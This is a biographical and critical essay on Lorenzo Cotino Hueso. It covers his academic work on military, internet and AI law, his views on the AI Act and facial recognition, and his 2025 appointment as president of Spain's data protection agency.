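# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso: constitutional lawyer and president of the Spanish data protection agency

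## Education, university career and early work on internet law

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso is a Spanish constitutional lawyer, a full professor at the Universitat de València and, since February 2025, president of the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), the independent Spanish authority that enforces data protection law. The term is five years, renewable once, according to the AEPD's *Lorenzo Cotino Hueso and Francisco Pérez Bes, appointed president and deputy* (2025). The agency mainly applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of personal data. His work also involves the AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, which bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for others according to their risk. A separate Spanish agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), is responsible for supervising AI.

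Cotino trained as a specialist in the constitutional law of the armed forces and turned to internet law at about thirty. He then spent more than a decade on free speech, public participation and access to official information online before AI and algorithms became his main subject.

### Military law first

He took his law degree at Valencia between October 1990 and June 1995 and has stayed at the university ever since. Most of the detail on these years comes from a CV he compiled around the end of 2022, *Curriculum Vitae académico de Lorenzo Cotino Hueso*. From 1997 to 1999 he followed a master's and doctoral programme in fundamental rights at ESADE, a business and law school in Barcelona, where he wrote a 127-page dissertation on the freedoms of teaching. At the same time he studied political science at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, and he finished that degree in 2001. He continued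 to work on education law as a second subject, publishing a 408-page book on the right to education in 2012, but his main work in the 1990s was on soldiers.

His doctoral thesis, *El modelo constitucional de Fuerzas Armadas* ("The constitutional model of the armed forces"), runs to 1,247 pages. Remedio Sánchez Ferriz, a professor of constitutional law at Valencia, supervised it, and the five examiners included Pedro Cruz Villalón, then president of the Constitutional Court. In a related piece from 1999, he compared how Germany and Spain had treated "relations of special subjection", the old doctrine under which people inside an institution such as a barracks or a prison have weaker rights than other citizens. A 2001 article concluded that military law is fully subject to the Constitution. His years of studying whether ordinary constitutional rights apply in a closed world with its own customs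 were reasonable preparation for work on the internet in 2004.

Sources give different dates for Cotino's thesis. His long CV puts the examination on 5 June 2000. The Universitat de València's research portal page, *Lorenzo Cotino Hueso*, gives 1999, and his shorter CV, also titled *Lorenzo Cotino Hueso*, gives June 2002. The 2002 date must be a mistake, since the same CV lists a Ministry of Defence prize that the thesis won in 2000. The portal may be using the academic year. June 2000 is the best supported date because only the long CV gives the exact day and names the committee.

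### Ranks, output and nineteen years as a substitute judge

Cotino became a *profesor titular* in 2002, one rank below *catedrático*, or full professor, the highest rank in a Spanish public university. To become a catedrático, a candidate needs accreditation, which Cotino obtained from the national quality agency ANECA in 2012, and must then win a competition for a particular post. The 2002 and 2012 dates come from his own account, though Cebrián Zazurca (2007), reviewing *Democracia, participación y voto a través de las nuevas tecnologías*, already describes him as a profesor titular. The Universitat de València (2017) appointed him catedrático of constitutional law by a resolution of 9 November 2017.

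The five years between accreditation and chair may only reflect the wait for a post. The Universitat de València (2017) announced that round of posts for internal promotion, within the year's public employment plan and with the regional government's permission, so an accredited candidate could not move up until a post existed. The Universitat de València (2024) was still filling chairs by internal promotion under a new university law.

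Counts of Cotino's publications vary between biographies. As a candidate for the AEPD, he told the Congreso de los Diputados (2025) that he had written 205 articles or chapters and 14 books, edited 26 works and given more than 530 lectures. An undated conference biography, IAMCR's *Lorenzo Cotino*, lists 8 books, over 100 articles and chapters and over 200 talks. These totals come only from his own CVs and speeches and from biographies that appear to draw on them. The book count is generous, since the thirteen books on the 2022 list include the thesis twice (a 2002 edition and the full text of 2007), two titles marked as in press, and a guide that fills 47 pages of a seminar collection. The articles are easier to check because he lists them one by one, mostly with page numbers.

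From 2000 to 2019 he also served as a *magistrado suplente*, or substitute judge, in the administrative chamber of the Valencian high court, the Tribunal Superior de Justicia de la Comunitat Valenciana. A substitute judge is a lawyer from outside the career judiciary whom a court calls on to fill a seat. The chamber hears disputes between public authorities and people or companies, such as those over fines or refused licences. He claims more than 900 judgments in his short CV and claimed more than 1,000 before Congress. He is the only source for both figures. He cited this experience to the deputies as evidence that he could apply law as well as write about it, since the president of the AEPD signs legal decisions.

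### From transparency to the internet

In his short CV, Cotino says he has concentrated on digital law since 2000, but judging by his publication list, the change was slower. His first listed text on the internet, written with Sonia de la Torre Forcadell, appeared in 2002. It dealt with the French litigation over Nazi material on Yahoo, a case about whether one country's courts can impose their limits on a site run from another. In 2003 he also published a report of about 120 pages on Spanish military law for a European comparison, and he ran a research project on military and defence law until at least 2004.

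Cotino's work on public transparency led him towards internet law, since the question of which documents citizens may see is closely related to what ministries must publish online. In 2001 he held a research fellowship at INAP, the state institute of public administration. In 2003 his essay on the theory and practice of transparency in Europe earned a special mention in one of INAP's prizes, and in 2004 he completed a postgraduate diploma at UNED with a study of why transparency had emerged as an idea in the European Union. By 2003 he was also writing about whether people who deal with the administration electronically keep the same equality and language rights as those who do so in person.

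In 2004 he founded the Derecho TICs network, a group of specialists in the law of information technology (TIC in Spanish), which he has led since. The AEPD's biography gives 2024 as the year he began coordinating it, apparently a misprint, because in 2007 Cebrián Zazurca had already described its founding in 2004 and its five congresses. The first congress met in the Valencia law faculty from 2 to 5 November 2004. Valencia's city council contributed 7,500 euros that month, and the education ministry added 11,000 and then 6,000 euros over the next few years.

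He then received larger grants. Between 2006 and 2009 he led fifteen researchers on the constitutional side of electronic government, the use of digital channels for official business. From 2010 to 2012 he directed seventeen on freedom of information in social networks, the theme of *Libertades de expresión e información en Internet*, a book he edited in 2011 that also covers privacy and the protection of minors. He worked on a project on social media and open government until 2015. All three projects examined what the guarantees in the Spanish Constitution of 1978 require online. The Constitution protects expression and information, gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs and provides for access to official files, but its drafters had newspapers, polling stations and paper records in mind.

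### Free speech with few judgments to go on

He set out his position on speech in *Libertad en internet*, a collection he edited (his CV dates it to 2007, though he often cites it as 2006). He wrote its introduction and a survey of about a hundred pages on Spanish case law. In *La primera sentencia general del Tribunal Constitucional sobre la libertad de expresión* (Cotino Hueso, 2023), he revisited both texts to see what the courts had resolved since.

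The survey started from the fact that no Spanish or European court had ruled on the constitutional basis of free expression online. Only lower Spanish courts had decided cases about online expression, and they had mostly treated them like any others. In the United States, the Supreme Court had already given online speech the same high protection as print in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), which struck down the Communications Decency Act. When Cotino searched a database in 2023, only about 30 of the 1,688 Spanish decisions containing both "freedom of expression" and "internet" dated from 2005 or before.

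Cotino goes on to argue that people exercise freedom of expression on the internet, but not everything sent over a network deserves the same protection, so courts need criteria for distinguishing a political blog from a sales offer. Everyone holds this freedom, but in practice Spanish law had protected professional journalists most strongly. Once anyone can publish, he argues, the content of a message should count for more than its author's status. "Public interest" also needs rethinking, because until then it had largely been determined by what editors in the press chose to publish. The medium matters too, in his view, because an insult in a tiny forum that exists for trading insults is not the same act as an insult on a newspaper's site.

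His strongest point, to my reader's eye as much as any lawyer's, concerned liability.

Someone who published online in Spain could face the 2002 act on information society services (Ley 34/2002), civil claims over honour or privacy, data protection law, copyright, consumer law, administrative fines and the criminal code, sometimes for the same content. Cotino held that so many legal threats frighten people out of lawful speech, which American lawyers call a chilling effect, and that this effect can itself violate freedom of expression. He also wanted guarantees from the private companies that decide what stays online. He thought self-regulation had to protect lawful but unpleasant content as well as pursue illegal content.

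Some scholars doubt that the internet needs so much legal doctrine of its own. *La libertad de expresión en internet y las redes sociales*, a study of court decisions, starts from the premise that the rules for speech online should resemble those offline. Andrés Boix, a colleague at Valencia, had already warned in a paper from the network's first congress that people often exploit the confusion around a new technology to upset settled legal balances further than the technology requires. This is a problem for Cotino's approach, because if protection varies with the medium, the context and the type of message, an authority that wants to restrict speech has several new grounds for doing so.

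Later rulings partly support each side. In judgment 8/2022, on a defamatory tweet, the Constitutional Court finally discussed social networks in general terms. It listed user characteristics that may matter, such as anonymity, fame or being a professional journalist, but did not explain how they affect the outcome, and Cotino thought the judgment a missed opportunity. He much preferred an October 2022 Supreme Court ruling on Women on Web, a foundation whose site gave advice on abortion pills and supplied them without prescription for a donation of 50 to 70 euros. Spain's medicines agency had ordered the service interrupted without going to a judge. The court held that Article 20.5 of the Constitution, which allows only a judge to order the seizure of publications, recordings and "other means of information", applies in principle to websites. It treated describing the pills as information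 and recommending them as expression, but offering them for payment as neither, so the agency could act against the offer, provided that the block reached no further than necessary.

This settles one of the main questions he had raised in the book, in the way he wanted. The court reached this result without a special doctrine for the internet. It reasoned that websites, though not strictly publications or recordings, count as "other means of information", a category already in the Constitution.

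### Participation, open government and the transparency council

In a long chapter of *Democracia, participación y voto a través de las nuevas tecnologías* (2007), Cotino criticised legislators' "weak legal commitment" to transparency and participation by electronic means. According to Cebrián Zazurca's summary of the chapter, the central state had legislated least, the regions unevenly, and local councils most but still timidly, with Barcelona as the model to follow. Cotino was frustrated that listed companies worked under detailed and complete rules while those for public bodies were rudimentary. He also considered electronic voting a narrow use of the technology, and thought that attention to it came at the expense of more promising forms of participation. In the title of an earlier chapter, he had compared electronic voting to building a house from the roof down. Cebrián Zazurca judged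 the 2007 volume uneven but indispensable for anyone studying the subject.

Martí (2008), in *Alguna precisión sobre las nuevas tecnologías y la democracia deliberativa y participativa*, argued that democratic participation is desirable provided that it can be of good quality, which for Martí means a commitment to deliberation. A legal duty to open more channels for participation does not guarantee that commitment. This objection weakens the case for more participation but barely affects the case for transparency, since a citizen can ask to see a contract without first deliberating with anyone.

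Openness also conflicts with privacy, and this brought Cotino towards the data protection law that he now enforces. He wrote about the conflict between data protection and freedom of information in the 2011 book, and returned to it after *Google Spain* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice recognised a right to be forgotten. The AEPD was a party to that case. The ruling requires a person's privacy to be weighed against the public's interest in the information, which depends partly on the person's role in public life. The title of Cotino's 2015 chapter includes, in quotation marks, the phrase "a false right, to be judged by a false court". By 2023 he was welcoming the Constitutional Court's decisions on the right to be forgotten because they had made the meaning of "public interest" somewhat clearer.

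In December 2015 he joined the Valencian transparency council, where he had to strike such balances himself. The council rules on complaints from people who have asked a public body for information and not received it, and many of the disputed files contain personal data. He told Congress that he had "naively" emailed his CV to every group in the regional parliament and offered to be president, and that a group without a candidate of its own had put him forward as a member. He counts about 200 decisions and reports in his short CV, but counted at least 500 decisions in the 2025 hearing. He may have counted differently each time. By the time of that hearing, the members' terms had been over for about five years, and he told the deputies that he was keen to leave.

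## From internet law to the regulation of artificial intelligence

Cotino turned to AI gradually, between about 2016 and 2020. In February 2025 he told the Congreso de los Diputados that he had consulted on data protection, big data and AI for nine years. He also said he had worked on AI with the state secretariat for digitalisation for more than seven years, trying to put the AI Act into practice. He cannot have spent all seven years on the AI Act, because the European Commission only proposed it in April 2021.

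His work on big data, the analysis of very large collections of data, dates from about 2017. From 2017 to 2021 the Valencian government funded research on the regulation of digital transformation and the collaborative economy through a grant. Valero Torrijos (2019) acknowledges this grant in *Las garantías jurídicas de la inteligencia artificial en la actividad administrativa*. From 2020 to 2022 Cotino led a national project, which the Universitat de València lists as "Rights and guarantees against automated decisions in environments of artificial intelligence, IoT, big data and robotics".

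An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, such as refusing a benefit. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly serious effects, but only if they rest "solely" on automated processing. Much of Cotino's work in these years concerns the partly automated decisions that this wording excludes.

### The DAIA network and its demands on public bodies

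On 1 April 2019 several research groups met at the law faculty in Toledo and founded the DAIA network, named after the Spanish initials for "administrative law and artificial intelligence". Cotino's Derecho TICs network joined it. He and Julián Valero, a professor of administrative law at Murcia, wrote the first draft of the founding text, Red DAIA's *Conclusions from the I International Seminar on Administrative Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

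The network's first complaint was that the public knew too little about how Spanish authorities used AI. Authorities already used it to choose sites for inspection, allocate subsidies, plan police patrols and identify schools at risk of high dropout, but the public learned of this mainly from superficial press and institutional reports. Its second complaint was about Article 22, whose special guarantees don't apply to semi-automated decisions. If a program recommends refusing a grant and an official signs the refusal, the decision counts as semi-automated, even though people habitually follow the program's recommendations. The network wanted lawyers to establish whether such decisions had really come from the official or the program.

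A larger meeting followed in Valencia on 10 and 11 October 2019, with more than forty specialists from six countries. Cotino wrote the first version of its closing text, Red DAIA's *Declaración final* (2019), dated 24 October. The guarantees it sets out become stricter as the stakes rise:

- For any use of AI, public bodies should publish the fact that they use it. They should also keep it traceable at every stage, including informal and preparatory ones, so that others can tell how much a human really decided. Where the system deals with individuals, they should assess its risks beforehand, very probably through a formal data protection impact assessment.
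- For fully automated decisions with significant effects, the impact assessment becomes compulsory. Public bodies must also carry out periodic quality checks and audits (independent ones where appropriate), limit and anonymise the data, explain the decision and let the person challenge it.
- Where the system handles sensitive data or data on minors, or helps to impose penalties, all of this should be tighter still. In some areas the law should forbid automated and even semi-automated decisions.

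The Toledo text had already called for access to the algorithm and its data, disclosure of who is responsible for the system, and contracts that hold private suppliers to the same standards. It also proposed reserving some decisions for humans, above all where an official or a judge has discretion.

None of this is binding, and part of it restates the GDPR. The main addition is the demand for traceability in preparatory work, because that is where a public body can most easily use an algorithm without any formal act that a citizen could contest. Both texts also consider requiring officials to give reasons when they depart from the algorithm's recommendation, which seems to conflict with that demand. Officials who must justify disagreeing, but not agreeing, have one more reason to simply approve the recommendation, a habit the Toledo text itself had warned about.

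The Valencia text is also more favourable to data use than one might expect from a future head of a data protection agency. Red DAIA favoured a broad interpretation of the rules on when public bodies may reuse personal data in AI systems, and expected that the law might one day require them to use AI in some settings. It worried that more than ten million people in small towns were missing the benefits of AI, even if they also avoided its dangers.

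Defining AI was also a problem. The network was following a lawsuit by Civio, a non-profit group, over Bosco, the program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. A program like this can determine people's rights without learning from data, so it may fall outside a strict definition of AI. According to *Una panorámica de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024), scholars of public law had no agreed test for what counts as AI, and Cotino proposed an inclusive concept for the public sector to avoid such gaps.

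### The charter, OdiseIA and the treatise

Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, which the government adopted in 2021, took up some of these ideas. Its section on AI extends explanation and human review beyond "solely" automated decisions and calls for an impact assessment when public bodies design algorithms for automated or semi-automated decisions. Cotino had proposed a further section on "guarantees of social impact". He then coordinated a book on the charter, *La Carta de Derechos Digitales* (Cotino Hueso, 2022).

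The charter has no legal force, which he regards as its main defect. The fullest account of his views before he took office is *Encuesta* (Cotino Hueso, 2025), his December 2024 answers to a law journal's survey on AI and fundamental rights. In it he complains that the "digital rights" in Spain's 2018 data protection act had neither the symbolic weight of a constitutional text nor enough detail to change anything, and he quotes a comedian's call for less samba and more work. An equality law, Ley 15/2022, turned part of the charter into legislation, but it only commits authorities to "promote" assessments of discriminatory bias, a commitment he finds rather soft.

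He also worked through OdiseIA, a Spanish association that studies the social and ethical impact of AI. A Universidad de Valencia programme lists him as OdiseIA's director of regulation and rights. The programme was for the presentation of another 2022 book, on rights and guarantees against AI and automated decisions. His last large academic work before joining the AEPD was coordinating a 38-author treatise on the AI Act. He told the deputies that it was the most important work on the subject and that an Italian publisher would bring it out in English.

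### Harm too small for a lawsuit

Most of this work is based on an argument about collective impact, which Cotino summarised for the Congreso de los Diputados in a few sentences and develops at length in the survey. It starts from how lawyers think about fundamental rights, where a right belongs to a person, somebody infringes it, and the person goes to court. Cotino traces this model to Roman law and says that law teachers, himself included, are partly to blame for its influence.

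He then argues that digital technology often does each person too little harm for the model to work. A person can't sue because a recommendation algorithm has made their news slightly angrier, but the same effect on millions of users may polarise a country. Similarly, an algorithm that helps to run health care or schools can change how a whole population fares without visibly wronging any one person. He compares this social harm to environmental damage, an analogy he takes from the legal scholars Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem and Alessandro Mantelero.

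Deriving a legal duty from this depends on constitutional doctrine. Besides protecting individuals, fundamental rights have what lawyers call an objective dimension, meaning that the whole legal order must put them into effect as principles. On that view, parliament has to act even when no individual has a claim. Cotino wants it to require prevention, through impact assessments and legal safeguards in the design of a system, and to provide for collective lawsuits, public participation and authorities with real powers to investigate and fine. Individual claims would remain, since some harms are plainly individual, as when a camera wrongly identifies a man as a fugitive.

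The evidence for damage to democracy is the weakest part of the argument. Cotino Hueso concedes that nobody has reliably proved that a disinformation campaign decided an election, with or without AI. The environmental analogy is also less helpful here than it seems, because inspectors can measure the chemicals in a river and compare them with a limit, but there is no agreed measure of damage to public debate. Without one, a regulator can hardly tell whether a preventive duty has worked. The argument is stronger for discrimination, because an auditor can find a pattern of bias across thousands of a system's decisions even if no single applicant could prove it.

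Europe already had preventive law in data protection, and he told the deputies that it had served as a "joker", or wild card, before there was any law on AI. In the survey he warns against relying on it too much. The GDPR requires an organisation to state in advance what it will use data for, but algorithms keep finding new correlations and new uses. It also requires organisations to collect as little data as possible, while those who train AI systems generally want a lot.

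### The price of prevention and the AI Act

Cotino told the Congreso de los Diputados that the preventive approach is "very costly" because it requires so many precautions, and that Europe is regulating "perhaps to excess". He said that Europe is winning the race for regulation, but that there is also a race for innovation.

This is a serious concession. A lawsuit burdens a company only when somebody alleges harm, but a preventive duty applies to every system within its scope, including those that would never have hurt anyone. Cotino argues in defence that violations will not normally occur if companies meet their obligations. That is an empirical claim, and he offers no figures for the harm avoided or the money spent. One can therefore accept his whole argument about collective harm and still think that a particular law is too demanding.

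He still views the AI Act favourably. In the survey he welcomes its bans on some systems, though he thinks the drafting leaves too much to later interpretation. He also approves of its main technique of concentrating the heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that are already dangerous, and systems that substantially influence decisions for some 25 listed purposes in areas such as employment, education, policing and justice. Providers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Because the test is influence on a decision, the law covers many of the semi-automated cases that worried the DAIA network in 2019.

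Cotino Hueso has two main reservations about the AI Act. It grew out of product safety law and its rules are aimed at manufacturers and the organisations that use their systems, so the people those systems affect come second. The Act gives them the right to complain and to receive an explanation, but he agrees with Aurelio López-Tarruella, a contributor to his treatise, that these rights remain largely good intentions. He also shares some of the industry's worry that registration, audits and dense paperwork will slow innovation in Europe.

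The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is broader than the AI Act, since its principles apply to systems of every risk level and countries outside Europe can join. Cotino thinks its value may be more symbolic than legal, and describes the convention as the poetry and the AI Act as the prose. He sees the quick signatures of the United States and Israel as a sign that the convention demands little.

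His better answer to the complaint about cost is that the lack of a law is expensive too. If an authority installs a useful system without a proper legal basis, a court may switch it off, as had already happened several times with facial recognition. He believes that the Constitution implies a duty to promote technological progress, and that people may one day claim a right to benefit from AI in health or education. He opens his chapter *Cómo abordar jurídicamente el impacto de la inteligencia artificial* (Cotino Hueso) by saying that constitutional law must guarantee, guide and contain innovation.

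### Facial recognition: regulate well or ban badly

In 2022, Cotino wrote about facial recognition, the technology that campaigners most wanted to prohibit, in the hundredth issue of the legal magazine *El Cronista*. The subtitle of *Sistemas de inteligencia artificial con reconocimiento facial y datos biométricos* (Cotino Hueso) translates as "Better to regulate well than to ban badly". He still thinks that the technology puts almost every constitutional right at risk, and that an individual-rights approach alone is like looking at the world through a straw.

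Much of the article distinguishes between uses that the public debate had treated as the same. Unlocking a phone compares one face with one stored template and affects almost nobody else. Scanning a street compares every passer-by with a list of wanted people, which treats them all as suspects. Other systems sort people by age, sex or ethnic origin, or infer their emotions, without identifying anyone. Cotino considers these at least as dangerous as identification. Yet the law in 2022 protected people less against them, because the GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when it is used to identify someone, and the draft AI Act mostly just required notice. He wanted lawmakers to class such systems as high-risk or, in some cases, ban them. The final AI Act partly did this by banning most emotion recognition at work and in education.

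He argues that the draft's famous prohibition banned very little. It covered only real-time identification for policing in publicly accessible places. Searches of recorded images fell outside it, as did private security in a supermarket unless it acted on behalf of the police. A judge or an independent authority could authorise even the forbidden uses in advance, for a fairly broad list of purposes.

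For any system that remains lawful, he demands a specific law that authorises it, shows that it is strictly necessary and proportionate, and contains its own safeguards. The last condition comes from the Constitutional Court's judgment 76/2019, on a provision that had let political parties collect data on people's political opinions. Cotino had joined the request that led the ombudsman to bring the case. By this standard, Spain had no valid law for any such system. He considered its 2021 act on police data, Ley Orgánica 7/2021, practically a cut and paste of the EU directive behind it, and the European Data Protection Board had said in May 2022 that merely restating the directive does not authorise anything. The AI Act does not provide the legal basis either, because listing a use as high-risk does not make it legal. Consent usually does not provide it either, because it means little between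 an employer and a worker or between a citizen and the state.

The practical safeguards apply throughout a system's life. Before using it, the operator carries out an impact assessment, publishes it as far as possible, consults the data protection authority, tests the system for errors and bias, and encrypts the facial templates. Once the system is running, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the operator keeps logs, informs the public and re-examines the results. Cotino acknowledges that repeating these duties in a separate statute for each system may add little if general law already imposes most of them. He suggests a framework law with rules for each type of use, to which short authorising laws could refer.

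The foreign cases mostly support his demand for a legal basis. Italy's data protection authority rejected a police recognition system, SARI, in April 2021 because it lacked one, and the Dutch authority raised the same objection to systems in the Netherlands. In Marseille, the French authority and then a court refused facial recognition at school gates as disproportionate. Buenos Aires used 300 cameras to look for fugitives and ran ten million queries, and the police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days after a false match. A judge suspended the system in April 2022, and a court annulled it that September.

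Other rulings fit less well. Hamburg's data protection authority ordered the police to stop using a system they had introduced around the 2017 G20 summit, but a court overturned the order, and the dispute was still unresolved when he wrote. A criminal court in San Sebastián accepted biometric systems in shops in 2019, although the AEPD was stricter about private security.

His account of the Welsh case is also incomplete. Police in Wales had compared crowds at large events with a list of wanted people, and the article reports that the courts approved this in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The appeal supports Cotino Hueso's thesis far better than the 2019 judgment, and by December 2024 he was listing Wales among the places where courts had struck systems down for lack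 of good legislation.

Supporters of a ban, who included the EU's data protection authorities and, to a large extent, the European Parliament, could still use his own evidence against him. Good regulation depends on a careful legislature, and Cotino says that the Spanish legislature copied out a directive without serious debate. A short, clear ban is easier to draft and check than a statute for every camera network. He would reply that the proposed ban was neither short nor clear, and that an absolute ban would also rule out useful applications in security and health. The first point is convincing, but the second depends on benefits that the article mentions without measuring.

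### Algorithms that assist judges

Cotino is bolder about using AI in the courts. He told the Congreso de los Diputados that he supports using it to help judges decide cases, not only to manage them, and that it could improve justice. He added that the hearing was not the place to discuss the subject, and that he would not be the right person to promote the idea if he became president of the AEPD. A Socialist deputy had just asked him about an August 2024 article in which he defended this use of AI, subject to legal guarantees.

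The chief guarantee is that the judge makes the decision, with the system only assisting. The AI Act classes such tools as high-risk, so its heavier duties apply to their providers. Cotino holds as a general rule that the Act does not authorise the uses it regulates, which implies that the courts would also need separate legislation. The Toledo conclusions add the idea of a right to a "significantly human decision" and include judicial discretion among the areas to protect.

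Silvia Barona Vilar, a professor of procedural law at Valencia, asks in the title of her article for *Derechos e Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a special issue of a law journal, whether justice with algorithms gives substance to procedural rights or liquidates them. Anna Levitina, of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, argues in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada* that the GDPR and the AI Act both require human supervision, Cotino's main safeguard, but don't adequately address its quality or how the supervisors fit into an organisation's system of control. A busy judge who approves a plausible automated draft, for example, may satisfy the rule while exercising very little judgment.

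Cotino can hardly dismiss this, because he and Valero made much the same point about officials in 2019. They proposed creating conditions in which people do not follow the algorithm automatically, but Red DAIA did not specify those conditions. In a court, they might include requiring judges to record a provisional view before seeing the algorithm's proposal, or checking how often judges depart from its proposals.

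## How he became president of the data protection agency

The government appointed Cotino president of the AEPD by royal decree on 25 February 2025. His predecessor's term had ended in 2019, and in 2022 the Supreme Court had annulled the first attempt to replace her, because the two main parties had agreed on the winners before the competition opened.

### What independence means and how the law protects it

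A data protection authority is independent if nobody it supervises can tell it what to decide. The AEPD supervises the government too, since ministries and police forces hold a great deal of personal data. The GDPR requires "complete independence", but each country may choose whether its parliament, its government, its head of state or an independent body appoints the head of the authority.

Under the AEPD's statute (BOE, 2021), the president takes instructions from no authority, may hold no other job, and can lose the post only for reasons listed in the law. Staff may not seek or accept instructions from any public or private body. These rules protect a president already in office, but the method of appointment also matters because a government could choose someone who would do what it wants without being told.

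Spain's 2018 data protection act and the statute set out five steps:

1. The justice ministry publishes an open call for candidates.
2. A selection committee assesses their merit, capacity, competence and suitability, and proposes the best.
3. The government sends its proposal for president and deputy to the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament, with a report giving reasons.
4. The house's Justice Committee questions the candidates and votes. A three-fifths majority ratifies the proposal. If the first vote falls short, a second follows at once, and more than half of the members are then enough, provided that they come from at least two parliamentary groups.
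5. The government makes the appointments by royal decree.

The lower threshold was controversial from the start. In an October 2018 debate in the Congreso de los Diputados, the liberal party Ciudadanos argued that parliament should elect the president, always by a three-fifths majority. Its spokesman warned that under the proposed system two large groups might divide the two posts between them. Artemi Rallo, a Socialist deputy who had once run the agency, defended involving both government and parliament as common ground for most parties.

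### The annulled competition

Mar España became head of the agency in July 2015 for a four-year term. Nobody replaced her in 2019, and she stayed on as acting head for more than five years.

In October 2021 the governing Socialists and the main opposition party, the Partido Popular (PP), made it known that they had chosen Belén Cardona as president and Borja Adsuara as her deputy. Cardona was a professor of labour law at Valencia and a senior official in the Socialist-led regional government. Adsuara was a digital law consultant who had held posts under PP governments. This account of the two candidates comes from Carlos Flores, a deputy for the right-wing party Vox, who had an interest in embarrassing both parties. But the privacy group noyb (2023) also reported the pact and called the renewal visibly politicised.

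The ministry published its call in BOE (2021) only in November, after the two names were public. According to the Ministerio de Justicia (2021), the selection committee included a Supreme Court judge, a constitutional lawyer from Barcelona and the director of Andalusia's transparency and data protection council. On 22 February 2022 the government sent Congress three names for each post, listed in BOE's *Orden JUS/133/2022, de 26 de febrero* (2022). The lists included Cardona and Adsuara, as well as Ricard Martínez, another Valencia law professor, who was a candidate for president.

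Martínez challenged the proposal in the Supreme Court even though it included him. The court suspended the process in March and annulled the proposal on 24 May, in judgment 608/2022. *Tribunal Supremo* (Gamero Casado, 2022), a digest of recent rulings, reproduces the central passage. The judges found a clear indication that the proposal was fundamentally flawed, because the selection process had been "mera apariencia" (mere appearance). This violated Martínez's fundamental right to compete for public office on equal terms and his right to a proper procedure.

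The government's lawyers conceded the case and the public prosecutor did not object, so the court did not have to weigh a defence of the process. That makes the judgment a weaker precedent than a contested ruling would have been. But the concession makes it hard to dismiss the case as a disappointed candidate's complaint.

The government's lawyers then asked the court how to carry out the judgment. According to BOE's *Orden PJC/720/2024, de 12 de julio* (2024), the court ruled on 14 September 2022 that the process should return to the 2021 call, with a new application period, and that the government must send Congress one name for each post instead of three. The ministry restarted the competition on 12 July 2024, 22 months later, and the order does not explain the delay.

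### Two nominations

Candidates had ten working days to apply. Flores counted thirteen applicants for the two posts, ten men and three women. The selection committee approved the final list on 13 November, according to the Ministerio de la Presidencia, Justicia y Relaciones con las Cortes (2024). The committee interviewed Cotino before choosing him. He said its members were a Supreme Court judge, a state lawyer, a data protection expert, a representative of the Basque data protection authority and two representatives of the justice ministry. A Socialist deputy later said the committee had chosen him unanimously.

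The government first proposed Cotino on 23 December 2024, but he was not appointed that year. BOE's *Orden PJC/28/2025, de 21 de enero* (2025) names Antonio Troncoso Reigada as the proposed deputy. Galan reported in *Lorenzo Cotino nominated head of Spain's Data Protection Agency* that Troncoso, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Cádiz, had directed Madrid's regional data protection agency.

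Troncoso withdrew before any hearing. Congress treated both his and Cotino's nominations as lapsed, so on 4 February 2025 the government proposed Cotino again, this time with Francisco Pérez Bes. BOE's *Orden PJC/110/2025, de 5 de febrero* (2025) records the withdrawal without giving a reason, and nobody gave one at the hearing. Speakers for the left-wing alliance Sumar and for the PP complained there about poor communication with the candidates, but neither linked this to Troncoso's decision.

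Pérez Bes, a practising lawyer, was a partner in a digital law consultancy and had been secretary general of INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, from 2014 to 2019. The AEPD said the selection committee had assessed both men, but the February order does not explain how Pérez Bes came to replace Troncoso.

### The hearing

The Justice Committee heard both candidates on 19 February 2025, in a session that lasted less than two hours, including the votes. According to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, Cotino cited three decades of academic freedom and nineteen years as a substitute judge as evidence of his independence. He added that he had always avoided party politics in his many media appearances.

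These are good reasons to think that he is used to making up his own mind. They are weaker evidence of his independence from the people he would supervise, since he had also advised the government on AI for years and consulted for private companies. The ban on other work ends such arrangements but does not settle what a president should do when a former client comes before the agency. None of the deputies asked him about this, and Sumar's speaker counted his knowledge of companies such as Telefónica in his favour.

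He then described the agency as completely congested. It had 248 staff and received about 24,000 complaints a year, a number he said was growing by 40% annually. He claimed that it had had the same number of staff when it received only 2,000 complaints in 2008 and 6,000 in 2012. That is doubtful, because noyb reports 185 employees for 2022, which would mean that the agency had since grown by about a third. The 40% growth must also be recent, since the rise from 6,000 to 24,000 complaints over about twelve years averages only 12% a year. If 40% growth continued through a five-year term, the agency would be receiving nearly 130,000 complaints a year by the end of it.

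Cotino spoke to the deputies about dealing with this by reorganising and getting more out of a team that was already very productive. He did not ask for more staff, though he warned later in the hearing that new work on AI would need resources. The agency's independence over staffing is limited in practice, because under the statute the president draws up the list of posts within criteria set by the finance ministry.

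The statute also requires a new president to approve a five-year strategic plan within six months, and he promised to be quicker. He planned to study how the agency worked in practice, then write a draft with his deputy and open it to civil society, the professions and public bodies. The final plan would have measurable indicators. He wanted to learn from the best authorities in the EU and from the British regulator, the ICO.

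His more specific proposals included:

- looking into why the agency lost about 20% of its court cases, and giving better answers to complainants, since it rejected many complaints as inadmissible;
- strengthening its technology unit, and working with universities and research centres on how new technologies can comply with the law;
- improving its online compliance tools for small companies and translating its guides into Spain's other official languages;
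- making the regional data protection authorities more visible, and helping researchers to reuse health data under the new European rules.

He also said he did not want people to see the agency as an obstacle to innovation. In his view, it had to apply the law, but it should also accompany new technologies and redirect them towards the public interest.

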